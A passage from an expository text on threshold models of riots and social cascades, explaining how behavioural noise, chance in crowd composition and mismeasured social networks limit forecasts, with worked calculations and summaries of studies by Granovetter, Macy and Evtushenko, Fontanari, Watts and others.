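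Noise might be expected to make crowds less predictable, since it adds a second source of chance to the first. Macy and Evtushenko tested this with computer simulations and found that a small amount of noise can do the opposite. They replaced Granovetter's rule, under which a person certainly joins once participation reaches their threshold, with a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group that took part in the previous round, both in percent. The number m sets how consistent people are. At any value of m, a person whose threshold has just been reached has a 50% chance of taking part. With m = 0.2, the main setting, a person has a 12% chance of taking part when L is 10 points below their threshold, and a 0.2% chance when it is 30 points below. As m grows, the rule approaches Granovetter's.

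In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, everyone also decides again each round, so a rioter can stop, which makes others more likely to stop too. If people could not leave, noise would produce a trivial result, because everyone would always have some chance of joining and the whole group would eventually join.

Macy and Evtushenko first tested the crowd with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, removing one person at random each time to leave a gap. With fixed thresholds, the riot stops at the gap, so its final size is equally likely to be anything from very small to almost complete. Across 100 such crowds, the standard deviation of the final size, which they call the standard error, was 31 points. With noise, the average size fell slightly, but the outcomes clustered around it, so the average was a modestly better prediction of any particular riot's size.

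The effect was much stronger for bell-shaped thresholds with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, which is almost exactly at the critical point. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 groups of 100 people from this distribution. With fixed thresholds, the riot reached nearly everyone in 25% of the groups and failed in the rest, so the standard deviation across groups was 42 points. With m = 0.2, every group reached full participation, and the variation between groups had almost vanished after about 25 rounds. More noise (m = 0.1) eliminated the variation in four rounds, while slightly less (m = 0.25) left a little. They call this result the predictability paradox.

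Their rule differs from Granovetter's by making people's behaviour random and their response to the crowd gradual. To separate the two effects, they ran a version that kept a sharp threshold but added a fixed error. People took part with a probability of 3% if their threshold had not been reached and 97% if it had. The groups still escaped the low levels where they had stalled, so randomness was enough without a gradual response.

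They then varied the group size, keeping the mean and standard deviation at the same percentages of the group:

| Group size | Fixed thresholds: average participation | Fixed thresholds: standard deviation | With noise (m = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | About 28 points | Standard deviation still 21 points after 100 rounds |
| 100 | 25% | 42 points | Everyone takes part within about 25 rounds |
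| 1,000 | 26% | 41 points | Everyone takes part within 10 rounds |

Macy and Evtushenko give two reasons why noise helps so little in the groups of ten. Chance differences in who belongs to the group leave bigger gaps between thresholds, and fewer people are available to bridge a gap by acting before their thresholds are met.

### Why noise gets the crowd past the gap

The widening that misled the questionnaire also explains these results. The calculation that follows is not in Macy and Evtushenko's paper. A person who follows their rule behaves exactly like someone who adds a fresh random number to their threshold each round and then applies Granovetter's rule. The random number has a logistic distribution, which closely resembles a bell curve, and its standard deviation is π/(√3 × m). For m = 0.2 this is about 9 points. In a large crowd, the share who take part in the next round is therefore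 the share whose threshold plus random number is at or below the current level. The relevant standard deviation is

√(12.2² + 9.07²) ≈ 15.2

which is well past the critical point. The share who act when nobody else does rises from about 2% to 5%, and the crowd clears its tightest level with a margin of about 4 points. Running the recursion on a bell curve of this width gives participation of 5%, 9%, 15%, 26%, 53%, 97% and then 100% in successive rounds. Seven rounds agrees well with Macy and Evtushenko's groups of 1,000, which took no more than ten. Groups of 100 take longer because the mix of people in some of them is unfavourable, and they stall until enough people happen to act in the same round.

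The version with a fixed 3% error works in a similar way. The recursion becomes

r(t + 1) = 0.03 + 0.94 × F(r(t))

which has the same form as the recursion with committed activists that Wiedermann and colleagues used. Here the 3% are different people each round. They lift the curve about 2.6 points clear of the 45-degree line at its tightest level.

Noise helps less when thresholds are evenly spread because it barely changes the middle of the distribution. The widened curve starts about 3.5 points above the line at zero participation and ends about 3.5 points below it at 100%, but it follows the line almost exactly in between. Riots move away from both extremes, and then little pushes them either way, which would explain why their sizes cluster loosely around the middle.

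The extra spread in measured thresholds is real if people's behaviour varies, but not if it comes from errors in the questionnaire. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 12.5, and people questioned twice give answers that vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the questionnaire is imprecise, the forecaster should remove this variation, which leaves a standard deviation of 11 and a forecast of two rioters. If people's willingness to riot really varies this much from one occasion to the next, 12.5 is the right figure and nearly everyone will riot. Repeating the questionnaire would show the same variation in both cases. To tell them apart, the forecaster would need to observe how consistently people act in the situation itself, or find an independent check on the questionnaire.

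So even exact knowledge of everyone's threshold is not enough to predict a cascade. In the crowd with a standard deviation of 11, a forecaster who knew every threshold but ignored noise would predict two rioters, but with m = 0.2 almost everyone would riot. The outcome changes at an m of about 0.34, where the noise has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Questionnaire error changes the forecast at the same standard deviation.

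### Where noise makes the outcome harder to predict

Macy and Evtushenko then simulated groups of 100 with every combination of mean and standard deviation from 0 to 99. With noise, the band of unpredictable groups that Granovetter had found disappeared within 100 rounds. But a second band appeared among groups that reliably fail to riot when thresholds are fixed, because they have too few instigators. With noise, people with higher thresholds sometimes act before their thresholds are met, which Macy and Evtushenko call spontaneous instigation. This can start a riot, so the outcome in these groups becomes uncertain.

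To find out how much of this uncertainty came from noise alone, they gave every group the same typical set of thresholds. Some groups were still unpredictable, but most of the unpredictability came from chance differences in who was in each group.

The widening explains where the second band lies, since noise moves the critical point but does not remove it. With a mean of 25 and m = 0.2, noise widens a threshold distribution with a standard deviation of about 8 to the old critical value of 12.2, so the sensitive region is now around 8. A forecaster who had treated the distance between 8 and 12.2 as a safety margin would lose nearly all of it.

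The length of the simulation also matters. In a supplement, Macy and Evtushenko varied m from 0.125 to 1 and ran the simulations for up to 500 rounds. With more noise, or more time for chance actions to accumulate, riots succeeded across a wider range of groups, but the unpredictable border did not shrink. Eventually, riots succeeded whatever the mean and standard deviation. A group below the critical point can settle at a low level of participation for a long time and still riot if enough people happen to act in the same round. A forecast that such a group will stay calm therefore needs to state the period it covers.

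In the simulations, noise didn't cause any riot to fail that would have succeeded with fixed thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko infer that unexpected failures of movements are more likely due to who was in the group, and unexpected successes to how individuals happened to behave. They suggest that spontaneous instigation may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. All their evidence comes from simulations, and they call for empirical work to separate the two causes.

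Their conclusion about failures may also depend on the kind of noise they chose, which errs evenly in both directions and so widens the distribution without shifting it. Kobayashi's *Social contagion induced by uncertain information* (2023) models people on a random network who can't see exactly how many of their contacts have joined. Each receives a noisy signal and joins if they are confident enough that the true share exceeds their threshold, which is the same for everyone. Uncertainty suppressed cascades that would have happened with perfect information when people required high confidence, but allowed cascades where they would otherwise have been impossible when people required little.

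Kobayashi also reran the simulations and, at each step, switched off everyone who had joined by mistake. The cascades that depended on uncertainty no longer occurred, so the mistakes had caused them. When these cascades did occur, most of the mistaken joiners were no longer mistaken by the end, because enough of their contacts had joined to meet their thresholds. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the average size of people's mistakes and whether people who are unsure tend to join or hold back.

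### Errors that people share

All the calculations so far assume that errors are independent across people. Independence keeps a large crowd close to its widened curve, because the random choices of many people average out. It also lets a forecaster correct for questionnaire errors by subtracting their variance.

Subtracting the error variance does not remove an error that everyone shares. If a questionnaire's wording makes everyone's threshold look two points lower than it is, that alone is enough to produce a false prediction of a cascade in the crowd whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 11.

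Shared noise in behaviour makes the outcome a matter of chance, however large the crowd. Suppose hot weather or a piece of news shifts everybody's threshold by the same random amount for the whole episode, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The crowd whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 11 then riots whenever the shift lowers them by more than 1.9 points, which happens about 42% of the time. If each person's threshold shifted independently, with the same standard deviation of 9 points, a large crowd would riot almost every time. A forecaster therefore has to know how strong people's random impulses are and how closely they coincide. The second question matters more when the agents are copies of one AI system.

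## Chance in who is present

Even if a forecaster knows a city's threshold distribution exactly and everyone in the city behaves consistently, the forecast can still be wrong. A riot depends on the people who happen to be in the square, and their thresholds rarely match the city's distribution exactly. Statisticians call this chance difference between a group and its population sampling variation.

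Granovetter showed how much it matters who happens to be present by imagining crowds of 100 people drawn at random from a city. In this city 1% of residents have a threshold of 0%, 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%. If a crowd matched the city exactly, everyone in it would riot. But only 1% of residents are instigators, with a threshold of 0%, so the chance that a crowd contains none is 0.99^100, or 37%. A further 14% of crowds contain exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so the riot stops at one person. Just over half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter.

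Few of the other crowds riot completely. A crowd of n people does so only if, for every L from 0 to n − 1, more than L of them have thresholds of L or lower. The same condition appears in an old puzzle about parking, in which n drivers enter a one-way street with n spaces, one at a time. Each drives to a favourite space and takes it, or the next free one if it is occupied. Everyone parks only if, for every j from 1 to n, at least j drivers favour one of the first j spaces. This matches the condition for a full riot if a threshold of L corresponds to favouring space L + 1. If drivers choose favourites at random, they all park with probability (n + 1)^(n − 1) / n^n. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026) applies this result to cascades. With n = 100, the probability of a full riot is 2.7%, although the city's distribution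 predicts that everyone will riot.

Two crowds from the same city, or from two cities with identical threshold distributions, can behave very differently merely because of who turned up. Granovetter conceded that treating every crowd as a random sample is a bit of a stretch, though he cited evidence that casual groups form more or less at random. People who go to a demonstration probably differ from people who stay at home. If so, a forecaster needs the threshold distribution among those likely to attend, and still has to allow for sampling variation.

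### The exact probability of each outcome

Fontanari derived the probability of every possible outcome in a group of any size. The group has N people, one of whom is an instigator, and the other N − 1 have independent random thresholds from the distribution F. The probability that the cascade stops at exactly k people, including the instigator, is

P(k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × Q(k) × (1 − F(k/N))^(N − k)

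The first factor, C(N − 1, k − 1), is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 people who join the instigator. Q(k) is the probability that the people in one such set have thresholds low enough for them to join, step by step, until k people are taking part. The last factor is the probability that all of the other N − k people have thresholds above k, so that nobody else joins.

Q(k) is the difficult part. It starts from Q(1) = 1, because the instigator always acts, and for larger k it follows from the smaller values:

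Q(k) = 1 − the sum over j from 1 to k − 1 of C(k − 1, j − 1) × Q(j) × (1 − F(j/N))^(k − j)

If only the instigator and the k − 1 chosen people could act, their cascade would stop at some size no greater than k. Each term in the sum is the probability that it stops at a particular size j below k. In that term, C(k − 1, j − 1) counts the possible sets of people who had joined by then, Q(j) is the probability that they recruited each other, and the last factor is the probability that the remaining k − j people all need more than j participants. Subtracting these probabilities from one leaves the probability that the cascade reaches k.

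A group of three is small enough to work out by hand. If thresholds are spread evenly, F(1/3) = 1/3 and F(2/3) = 2/3, so each of the two bystanders needs one, two or three participants with equal probability. (A bystander who needs three never joins, since there are only two other people.) The recursion gives

Q(2) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

Q(3) = 1 − (2/3)² − 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3

and the formula for P(k) then gives

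P(1) = (2/3)² = 4/9, P(2) = 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, P(3) = 1/3

Listing the cases confirms this. Of the nine equally likely pairs of thresholds, (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1) bring in everyone, (1,3) and (3,1) stop the cascade at two people, and the other four leave the instigator acting alone.

For evenly spread thresholds, Fontanari proved that the recursion simplifies to Q(k) = k^(k − 2) / N^(k − 1), so the chance that everybody joins is 1/N. In a group of 100 it is 1%, lower than the 2.7% in Granovetter's city, because about 63% of these groups contain at least one bystander who needs 100 participants and so never joins, while Granovetter's city has none. In these random groups of 100, the instigator acts alone 37% of the time, and the average riot has about 12 people. As groups grow, the average share that joins shrinks roughly as √(π/(2N)), which is 1.25% for 10,000 people and 0.125% for a million.

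The formula holds for any continuous distribution, but rounding errors make the recursion unreliable in groups larger than about 100, so larger groups require simulation or approximation.

### How the uncertain zone shrinks with size

Near a critical point, a small difference between a group and the population it is drawn from decides the outcome. Ishikawa and Fontanari calculated how near the critical point this happens, using their model of movements with a block of committed activists. Everyone else's thresholds follow a hump-shaped distribution, the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, whose cumulative distribution function is F(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

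In an infinite population at the critical committed share, 1/9, the curve touches the 45-degree line at 25% participation, because F(1/4) = 5/32 and

1/9 + 8/9 × 5/32 = 1/4

A movement with exactly the critical share settles at 25% of the population, and one with slightly more reaches 100%. In a finite population, the probability that everybody joins instead rises gradually as the share increases.

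To find how gradual, consider the 25% level, where the movement has most trouble getting through. On average 5/32 of the uncommitted people are willing to join there, but the number varies by chance from group to group. The standard deviation of the total share willing to take part is

√(8/9 × 5/32 × 27/32 / N) ≈ 0.342/√N

Each extra committed person raises the number willing at that level by 27/32 of a person on average, since 5/32 of those who become committed would have been willing anyway. Dividing the chance variation, 0.342/√N, by 27/32 gives the equivalent change in the committed share, 0.406/√N. That is about 13 people in a group of 1,000 and about 406 in a population of a million.

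The critical number in a group of 1,000 is 111. According to this approximation, going from 13 activists below it to 13 above raises the chance of a complete cascade from about 16% to about 84%. Measured in people, the uncertain zone widens as √N, but as a share of the population it narrows as N^(−1/2). The formula that Ishikawa and Fontanari derive from this argument gives the following chances that everybody joins:

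| Committed share | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.3% | Practically 0 |
| 11.1% (critical) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12% | 76% | 98.6% | Practically 100% |

At the critical share, a larger population does not make the outcome more predictable. Even in the limit of infinite size, half the groups stall near 25% participation and half reach 100%, so no group ends near the average of 62.5%. Away from the critical share, the final number becomes predictable as the population grows. With 10% committed in a population of a million, participation settles at about 167,000 people, with a standard deviation of about 1,000.

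The approximation overestimates the probability of a cascade because it considers only whether a group gets past the 25% level, and a group can get past that level but stall at one nearby. At a small distance d from 25%, the average gap between curve and line has changed by an amount proportional to d², while chance has changed the group's own gap by about √(d/N). Close to 25%, the chance variation is larger and can create a barrier that the average curve doesn't have. The two changes are equal when d is about N^(−1/3), where both are about N^(−2/3). The effect is therefore about N^(−1/6) times the main chance variation, which is about N^(−1/2).

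That factor shrinks slowly as the population grows. It is 0.1 for a million people, and halving it takes 64 times as many. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, the chance of success was still visibly below the formula's value in populations of 10 million. The same effect probably helps explain why only about a quarter of Macy and Evtushenko's larger groups with fixed thresholds succeeded near the critical point, when the theory gives one half for infinite size.

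Groups that stall do so somewhat below 25%. The gap is parabolic near the tight level, so an extra barrier of height N^(−1/2) stops the cascade a distance on the order of N^(−1/4) short of that level. In a population of a million, groups that stall stop at about 23.8% on average.

The uncertain zone is wider still when participation rises to 100% without a jump. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's example, F(x) = x^1.5, so high thresholds are more common than low ones. With 30% committed, participation settles at about 82%, and it climbs smoothly to 100% as the committed share approaches one third. Near that point, the outcome depends on the few people who hold out. If there are z holdouts, chance changes their number by about √z, and the tendency of the cascade to stop short is proportional to z²/N. The two effects are similar in size when z is about N^(2/3), so at the critical share the holdouts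 make up a fraction of the population proportional to N^(−1/3). In simulations of 128,000 people, that fraction was about 3%.

Extra activists have little effect there because they reduce the holdouts only in proportion to how many are left. A change ε in the committed share matters once εz is comparable to √z. Since z is about N^(2/3), this happens when ε is about N^(−1/3). Ignoring constant factors, the zone in a population of a million is about 1% of the population wide, compared with 0.1% when there is a jump.

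### When one person starts it

In these examples the activists are a fixed share of the population, so a larger population has more of them and chance variation averages out. But if a cascade starts with a single instigator, its first few steps depend on a handful of people, however large the crowd is.

Suppose the density of thresholds just above zero is λ. In a large crowd, when j people have joined the riot, about λj others are willing to join on average, so each early rioter brings in λ more. This is a branching process, which biologists use to model the survival of family lines. For λ = 1/2, the instigator acts alone 61% of the time, and the average cascade has two people, whether the crowd numbers a thousand or a million. Fontanari credits Zeraoulia with proving this limit, which corrected an average of 1.2 that he had earlier estimated from simulations.

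The same reasoning limits forecasts that a cascade will succeed. If F(x) = 2x − x², then F(x) is above x at every level between 0 and 100%, and the recursion predicts that everybody joins. Each early rioter brings in two more on average. By the standard formula for branching processes, the chance q that a chain started by one instigator dies out early satisfies q = e^(−2(1 − q)), which gives about 20%, even in a city of a million. With five instigators, all five chains would have to die out, which has a chance of about 0.03%.

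With a lone instigator, the uncertain zone can also shrink far more slowly than any power of N. Suppose that near zero F(x) is about βx^α, where β is below one and α is close to one. The number of people willing to join the instigator is then about β × N^(1 − α). To change that number substantially, α must change by about 1/ln N, which is 0.07 for a million people and still 0.036 for a trillion.

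### Cascades that ought to fail

A forecaster might also want to know the chance of a cascade when the average distribution predicts none. Fontanari's paper on large deviations, the branch of probability theory that deals with very unlikely averages, gives this chance for a single instigator. With the hump-shaped thresholds but no committed activists, hardly anyone has a threshold near zero, so the recursion predicts that the riot will die at once. It grows only if the crowd happens to contain enough people with low thresholds to keep it going at each stage.

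Fontanari's method finds the most likely crowd that can keep a cascade going. Relative entropy measures how unlikely a random sample from one distribution is to look like another, and the probability of such a sample falls exponentially with its size. The most likely crowd is the one whose threshold distribution has the lowest relative entropy, and that value determines how fast the chance of a cascade shrinks as crowds grow.

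In the solution for hump-shaped thresholds and a riot of the whole crowd, thresholds up to 25% are evenly spread, with just enough people at each level to bring in the next, like a smaller version of Granovetter's first crowd. Thresholds above 25% keep their usual proportions. A crowd of 100 would have about 25 people with thresholds below 25%, compared with an average of 16.

About 1% of random crowds have at least 25 such people, but they must also be spread evenly, and chance tends to put most of them near the top of that range. Fontanari's formula accounts for both requirements and gives a chance proportional to e^(−0.0945N), apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. The chance is below one in 10,000 for a crowd of 100 and around one in 10^41 for a crowd of 1,000, so this kind of surprise is practically possible only in small crowds.

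The shape of the threshold distribution determines how much the spacing matters. If the density falls steadily as thresholds rise, the lucky crowd needs only enough people with low thresholds, with no special spacing. If the density rises steadily, the lucky crowd's thresholds are evenly spread throughout. If the density is U-shaped, they keep their usual proportions at the bottom and are evenly spread higher up. In Fontanari's simulations of groups of 100 to 1,600 people, the lucky crowds' thresholds had the distributions that the formulas predicted.

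This corrected a mistake in his earlier paper, which had assumed that the order of recruitment stops mattering in large populations. On that assumption, Q(k) is roughly F(k/N)^k, the chance that k people all have thresholds of k or lower. For a riot that includes everyone, this formula gives a probability of one for any distribution, because nobody's threshold exceeds 100%. The main scaling laws for average riot size still held after the correction.

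The crowd in such a riot would contain far more people with low thresholds than the city's distribution implies, so an observer who saw the riot or surveyed the rioters would think the city's population more volatile than it is.

### What a forecaster can still predict

A crowd is a sample of its city, so even a forecaster who knows the city's population perfectly can give only a probability for each outcome. That probability is closer to 0 or 1 when the crowd is larger or the forecast's margin is wider. If a share F of the city is willing to join at a given level of participation, the share willing to join in a crowd of N has a standard deviation of √(F(1 − F)/N). The forecast is reliable when the margin is several times larger than this standard deviation.

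Take cities with the bell-shaped thresholds used earlier, with a mean of 25. The forecast is a riot of nearly everyone if the standard deviation is 13, and a tiny one if it is 11. Checking a single level on the way up gives a limit on how often random crowds contradict each forecast:

| Crowd size | Standard deviation 13: chance that the riot stalls at 5.5% or below | Standard deviation 11: chance that the riot gets past 7.3% |
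|---|---|---|
| 100 | At least 41% | At most 14% |
| 1,000 | At least 7% | Below 1% |
| 10,000 | About one in a million | Practically zero |

The first column gives minimum chances because a riot can stall at other levels too. The second gives maximum chances because a riot that gets past 7.3% must still get past every other level. With perfect knowledge of the city, a prediction of a riot is little better than a coin toss for a crowd of 100 but almost certain to be right for a crowd of 10,000.

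A forecaster who cannot predict what one small crowd will do may still be able to predict what will happen over many crowds. Granovetter used this idea to reinterpret a finding by the sociologist Seymour Spilerman, who studied racial disorders in American cities from 1961 to 1968. Spilerman found that the absolute size of the Black population was the city characteristic that best predicted the number and severity of disorders. He thought this reflected how many individuals were prone to disorder. Granovetter suggested instead that larger communities had more incidents at which a crowd could gather. If each crowd has a 10% chance of turning into a large riot, the chance of at least one riot is 10% in a town with one incident and 65% in a city with ten, even though the residents' thresholds are the same. A forecaster could estimate the city's risk without being able to predict which crowd would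 riot.

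## Errors about who observes whom

The recursion assumes that everyone in a crowd sees and responds to everyone else. Granovetter thought this was often inappropriate. He cited the 1965 riot in the Watts district of Los Angeles, for which Margaret Stark and her colleagues counted more than 1,850 separate incidents across a wide area over five days. People there presumably responded to what was happening near them rather than to the share of the whole district that had joined. To predict a cascade, a forecaster who knows every threshold exactly would still need to know whom each person watches.

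### Friends who count double

Even in a crowd where everyone is visible, some people have more influence than others. Granovetter supposes that a friend has twice the influence of a stranger, and considers someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100 where 48 people are rioting. If this person counted everyone equally, they would not join. But if they have 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and count each friend twice, they perceive 15 × 2 + 33 = 63 rioters and 5 × 2 + 47 = 57 others. The perceived share of rioters is 63/120, or 52.5%, so they join.

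This person therefore joins at 40 rioters if all 20 friends are among them, and at 60 if none are. A forecaster who has correctly measured the threshold as 50% but knows nothing about the friendships can be wrong by ten people in either direction.

Granovetter's co-worker Douglas Danforth simulated the effect on whole crowds. He kept the thresholds fixed, generated random friendship networks, and ran the recursion on each. In the altered crowd, where nobody has a threshold of 1, the number of rioters barely changed from one and rarely exceeded five to ten. In the crowd with one person at each threshold, almost any friendship network changed the outcome from 100 rioters. For most combinations of friends' influence and number of friends, the most common result was a single rioter.

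A short calculation suggests why. In the uniform crowd, the riot spreads only if the person with a threshold of 1% follows the instigator. Suppose this person has 25 friends present, each counting double. If the instigator is a stranger, the perceived share of rioters is 1/125, or 0.8%, which is too low. If the instigator is a friend, it is 2/125, or 1.6%, which is enough. With random friendships, the instigator is a stranger about three times in four, and the riot ends there. In the altered crowd, the lowest threshold after the instigator's is 2%, so even a friend of the instigator stays out. With 25 friends each, friends would have to count triple before anyone followed.

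### When people see only a few others

In a large population, most people see only a small part of it. As a simple case, suppose each person watches k others chosen at random, and joins once the share of those k who have joined reaches their threshold. In a very large population the recursion becomes

r(t + 1) = the sum over m from 0 to k of C(k, m) × r(t)^m × (1 − r(t))^(k − m) × F(m/k)

The factors before F(m/k) give the probability that exactly m of the k people a person watches have joined, and F(m/k) is the share of people for whom that is enough to make them join.

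With the bell-shaped thresholds that have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 11, about 2% of people riot if everyone watches everyone. If each person watches 20 others, participation stalls at between 3% and 4%. If each watches ten, nearly everybody riots, although nobody's threshold has changed.

The difference comes from chance in whom people see. When 3% of the population is rioting, someone watching ten others has a 26% chance of seeing at least one rioter, which makes participation look like 10% or more. Most people see no rioters and underestimate participation, but few of them would have joined at 3% anyway. As with questionnaire errors, more people can be brought in by mistake than kept out.

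### Watts's condition for a global cascade

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, asked when a single starter can set off a cascade that reaches a sizeable share of a very large population. His answer depends on the people he calls vulnerable, those whom one active neighbour can tip. A person with k neighbours is vulnerable if their threshold is no higher than 1/k, the share that one neighbour represents. In an example from Watts and Dodds (2009), in *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, everyone has a threshold of 18%, so someone with five neighbours is vulnerable (one in five is 20%) but someone with six is not (one in six is about 16.7%).

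In a large, sparse random network, a young cascade hardly ever reaches the same person from two sides. It can spread only through vulnerable people, so a global cascade requires a connected cluster of them that extends through the whole network. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* gives the boundary as a formula. Let P(k) be the share of people with k neighbours, ρ(k) the share of those who are vulnerable, and z the average number of neighbours. Global cascades become possible when

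the sum over k of k(k − 1) × ρ(k) × P(k) exceeds z

This comes from following a tie from someone who has just joined. The person at the other end has k neighbours with probability kP(k)/z, because a tie is more likely to lead to someone with many ties. If that person is vulnerable, they join and expose k − 1 others. The sum divided by z is therefore the average number of new ties that each tie activates, and the chain can keep growing only if that number is above one.

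The table applies the formula to a network in which everyone has the same threshold and ties form purely at random, so the number of neighbours follows a Poisson distribution.

| Threshold | Most neighbours a vulnerable person can have | Average number of neighbours at which a global cascade is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 1.0 to 7.5 |
| 18% | 5 | 1.0 to 5.8 |
| 22% | 4 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| 30% | 3 | None |

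Below the range, the network is split into small, disconnected groups. Above it, people have so many neighbours that one neighbour's choice seldom changes their own.

A forecaster can therefore misjudge the thresholds, the ties, or both. Any threshold between 16.7% and 20% gives the same range of average neighbours in which a global cascade can occur, but raising the estimate from 19% to 21% lowers the top of that range from 5.8 to 3.9. If thresholds are 18% and people have six neighbours on average, no global cascade can occur, but a survey that missed one tie in six at random would find an average of five, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that one could. In a network with an average of 1.1 neighbours, the same omission would make a possible cascade seem impossible.

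If watching is one-way, a person's vulnerability depends on how many others they watch, as *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* sets out, while their power to pass the behaviour on depends on how many watch them. A forecaster who knew only that two people were connected would not know which of these numbers to raise for each person.

The arrangement of ties matters as well as their number. Watts and Dodds simulated networks of 10,000 people in groups of ten, with thresholds of 15%. Cascades occurred at a higher average number of neighbours than in purely random networks, because members of a close-knit group reinforce one another. When a whole group of ten started together, the behaviour could spread even if the average person had ten times as many neighbours as the best-connected vulnerable person. In a random network, starting with ten people instead of one makes a global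 cascade more likely where it could already happen, but doesn't make it possible anywhere else. A forecaster who knew the thresholds and the number of ties but not the groups would wrongly rule such cascades out.

### Forecasts from mismeasured networks

Few data sets record who influences whom. Watts and Dodds point out that email records from a university show who talks to whom, but very little about who pays attention to whom. Researchers have studied how errors in the recorded ties affect forecasts, though much of their work concerns simple contagion, in which one contact can be enough, as with a disease.

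Adiga, Kuhlman and colleagues (2014), in *Sensitivity of Diffusion Dynamics to Network Uncertainty*, compared a simple contagion with a threshold model. They added ties between random pairs of people in 20 networks, nearly all from real data, so that each person gained ε ties on average. In their simple contagion, the independent cascade model, each newly active person has one chance to activate each neighbour, with probability p, and so activates about εp others through the added ties alone. They proved that, in networks where transmission is otherwise weak, the added ties turn a small outbreak into a large one when εp passes one.

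With p at 0.2, ten extra ties per node raised the average outbreak from 8% to 82% in a network of internet systems with about four ties each, and from 38% to 89% in a Wikipedia voting network with about 28 ties each. Ten ties is a very large error in the first network, where it more than triples the number of connections. Much smaller errors were enough when p was nearer the critical probability. In the Epinions social network, where people have about 11 ties and the critical probability is around 0.15, less than one extra tie per person triggered the jump in outbreak size when p was 0.12.

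Their linear threshold model was much steadier. It draws each person's threshold at random between 0 and 100% and compares it with the share of that person's neighbours who have joined. Adiga and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average number of people reached that rises only in proportion to ε. In simulations with up to 100 extra ties per person, the average hardly changed when one person in 10,000 started, and changed more when one in 100 did. This is probably because someone with more neighbours has more chances to see a joiner, but each joiner is a smaller share of what they see. The independent cascade model lacks this offsetting effect.

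This gives a forecaster only limited reassurance. Adiga and colleagues drew new thresholds for every run and averaged the results, so they tested a forecast of the average outcome. Danforth's simulations tested forecasts for a particular group with known thresholds, and those forecasts broke down in the uniform crowd. Adiga and colleagues also added ties at random, whereas real omissions may follow a pattern. In both of their models, wrong ties affected the timing of the spread more than its final size.

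*Non-Robustness of Diffusion Estimates on Networks with Measurement Error* (Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2024) gives a more pessimistic result, though only for simple contagion. The forecaster knows where the spread begins, the chance that it passes along a tie, and almost every tie. As the population grows, the share of missing ties shrinks to zero, but the predicted number of people reached also shrinks to zero as a fraction of the true number.

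The proof assumes that in the observed network the number reached grows as a power of time, as it does when something spreads across a map from each place to its neighbours. It also assumes that the forecast is for the medium run, after the spread has left its starting area but before it has covered the network. A missed tie can then carry the spread to an untouched region, where it grows as a new outbreak and spreads through more missed ties. Together, these outbreaks eventually grow much larger than the one the forecaster predicted.

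In simulations where about one person in ten had a missing tie, forecasts were too low by 22% to 83%. Chandrasekhar and colleagues also built a travel network for the American Southwest, in which two census tracts counted as connected if enough people moved between them. Raising the cut-off from five people to six made the forecast 56% too low. The forecaster could still correctly estimate how many others each early case would activate, so a correct estimate of that number isn't evidence that the forecast is sound. A follow-up survey may not help either. In one of their examples, with a population of a million, a perfect survey of 13,800 people would reveal almost nothing about the missing ties.

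This result does not carry over directly to thresholds. A missed tie delivers only one exposure, and *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) notes that long-range ties may then fail to help the spread or even hinder it. A tie to someone who has not joined lowers the share of joiners that a person sees. The missed tie starts a new outbreak only if one contact is enough to tip the person at the far end. Such people may not be rare, since *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles and Mossel, 2018) points out that even studies offered as evidence for thresholds find a substantial chance of adoption after one contact. The more people one contact can tip, the more seriously a forecaster should take Chandrasekhar and colleagues' warning.

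### Where the margin is wide

Granovetter expected the network to matter little when a crowd's equilibrium is very stable and to overwhelm individual preferences when it is unstable. The sizes of the errors support this as long as people can see the whole crowd. Suppose 7% of a crowd of 100 is rioting and each person has 20 random friends who count double. The share of rioters that people perceive then has a standard deviation of just under one point across the crowd. That is nearly as large as the margin in the uniform crowd, but much smaller than the margins for bell-shaped thresholds, which are 12.7 points when the thresholds have a standard deviation of 5 and 10.5 points when it is 20.

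Both forecasts also hold if each person watches only ten random others. The crowd stays calm when the standard deviation is 5, and nearly everyone riots when it is 20.

The forecast of calm fails if people watch only four others. Suppose one outsider starts a riot in a large population whose thresholds have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. If everyone saw everyone, about 21% of the population would have to be rioting before the riot could sustain itself. But to someone watching four people, one rioter is 25%, and half the population has a threshold at or below that. On average, each rioter has four watchers and recruits two of them. By the branching formula used earlier for a single instigator, the riot dies out about one time in five and otherwise spreads to nearly everyone. The margin of 12.7 points, which was correct for a crowd in which everyone sees everyone, does not prevent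 this.

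## What has been achieved in measuring people's thresholds

Thresholds are hard to measure before people act on them, so Granovetter suggested inferring them from the order in which people joined, taking the number who joined before each person as that person's threshold. He called this procedure tautological, because the inferred thresholds must reproduce the sequence they came from, but he thought it could still help to predict thresholds elsewhere.

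### Why the order of joining overstates thresholds

Suppose someone would join a protest as soon as two others had, but she does not look up until five people have joined. She then joins at once, and an observer who takes the number of people who had already joined as her threshold records it as 5 instead of 2. This method can set a threshold too high but never too low, because people do not join before their threshold is reached.

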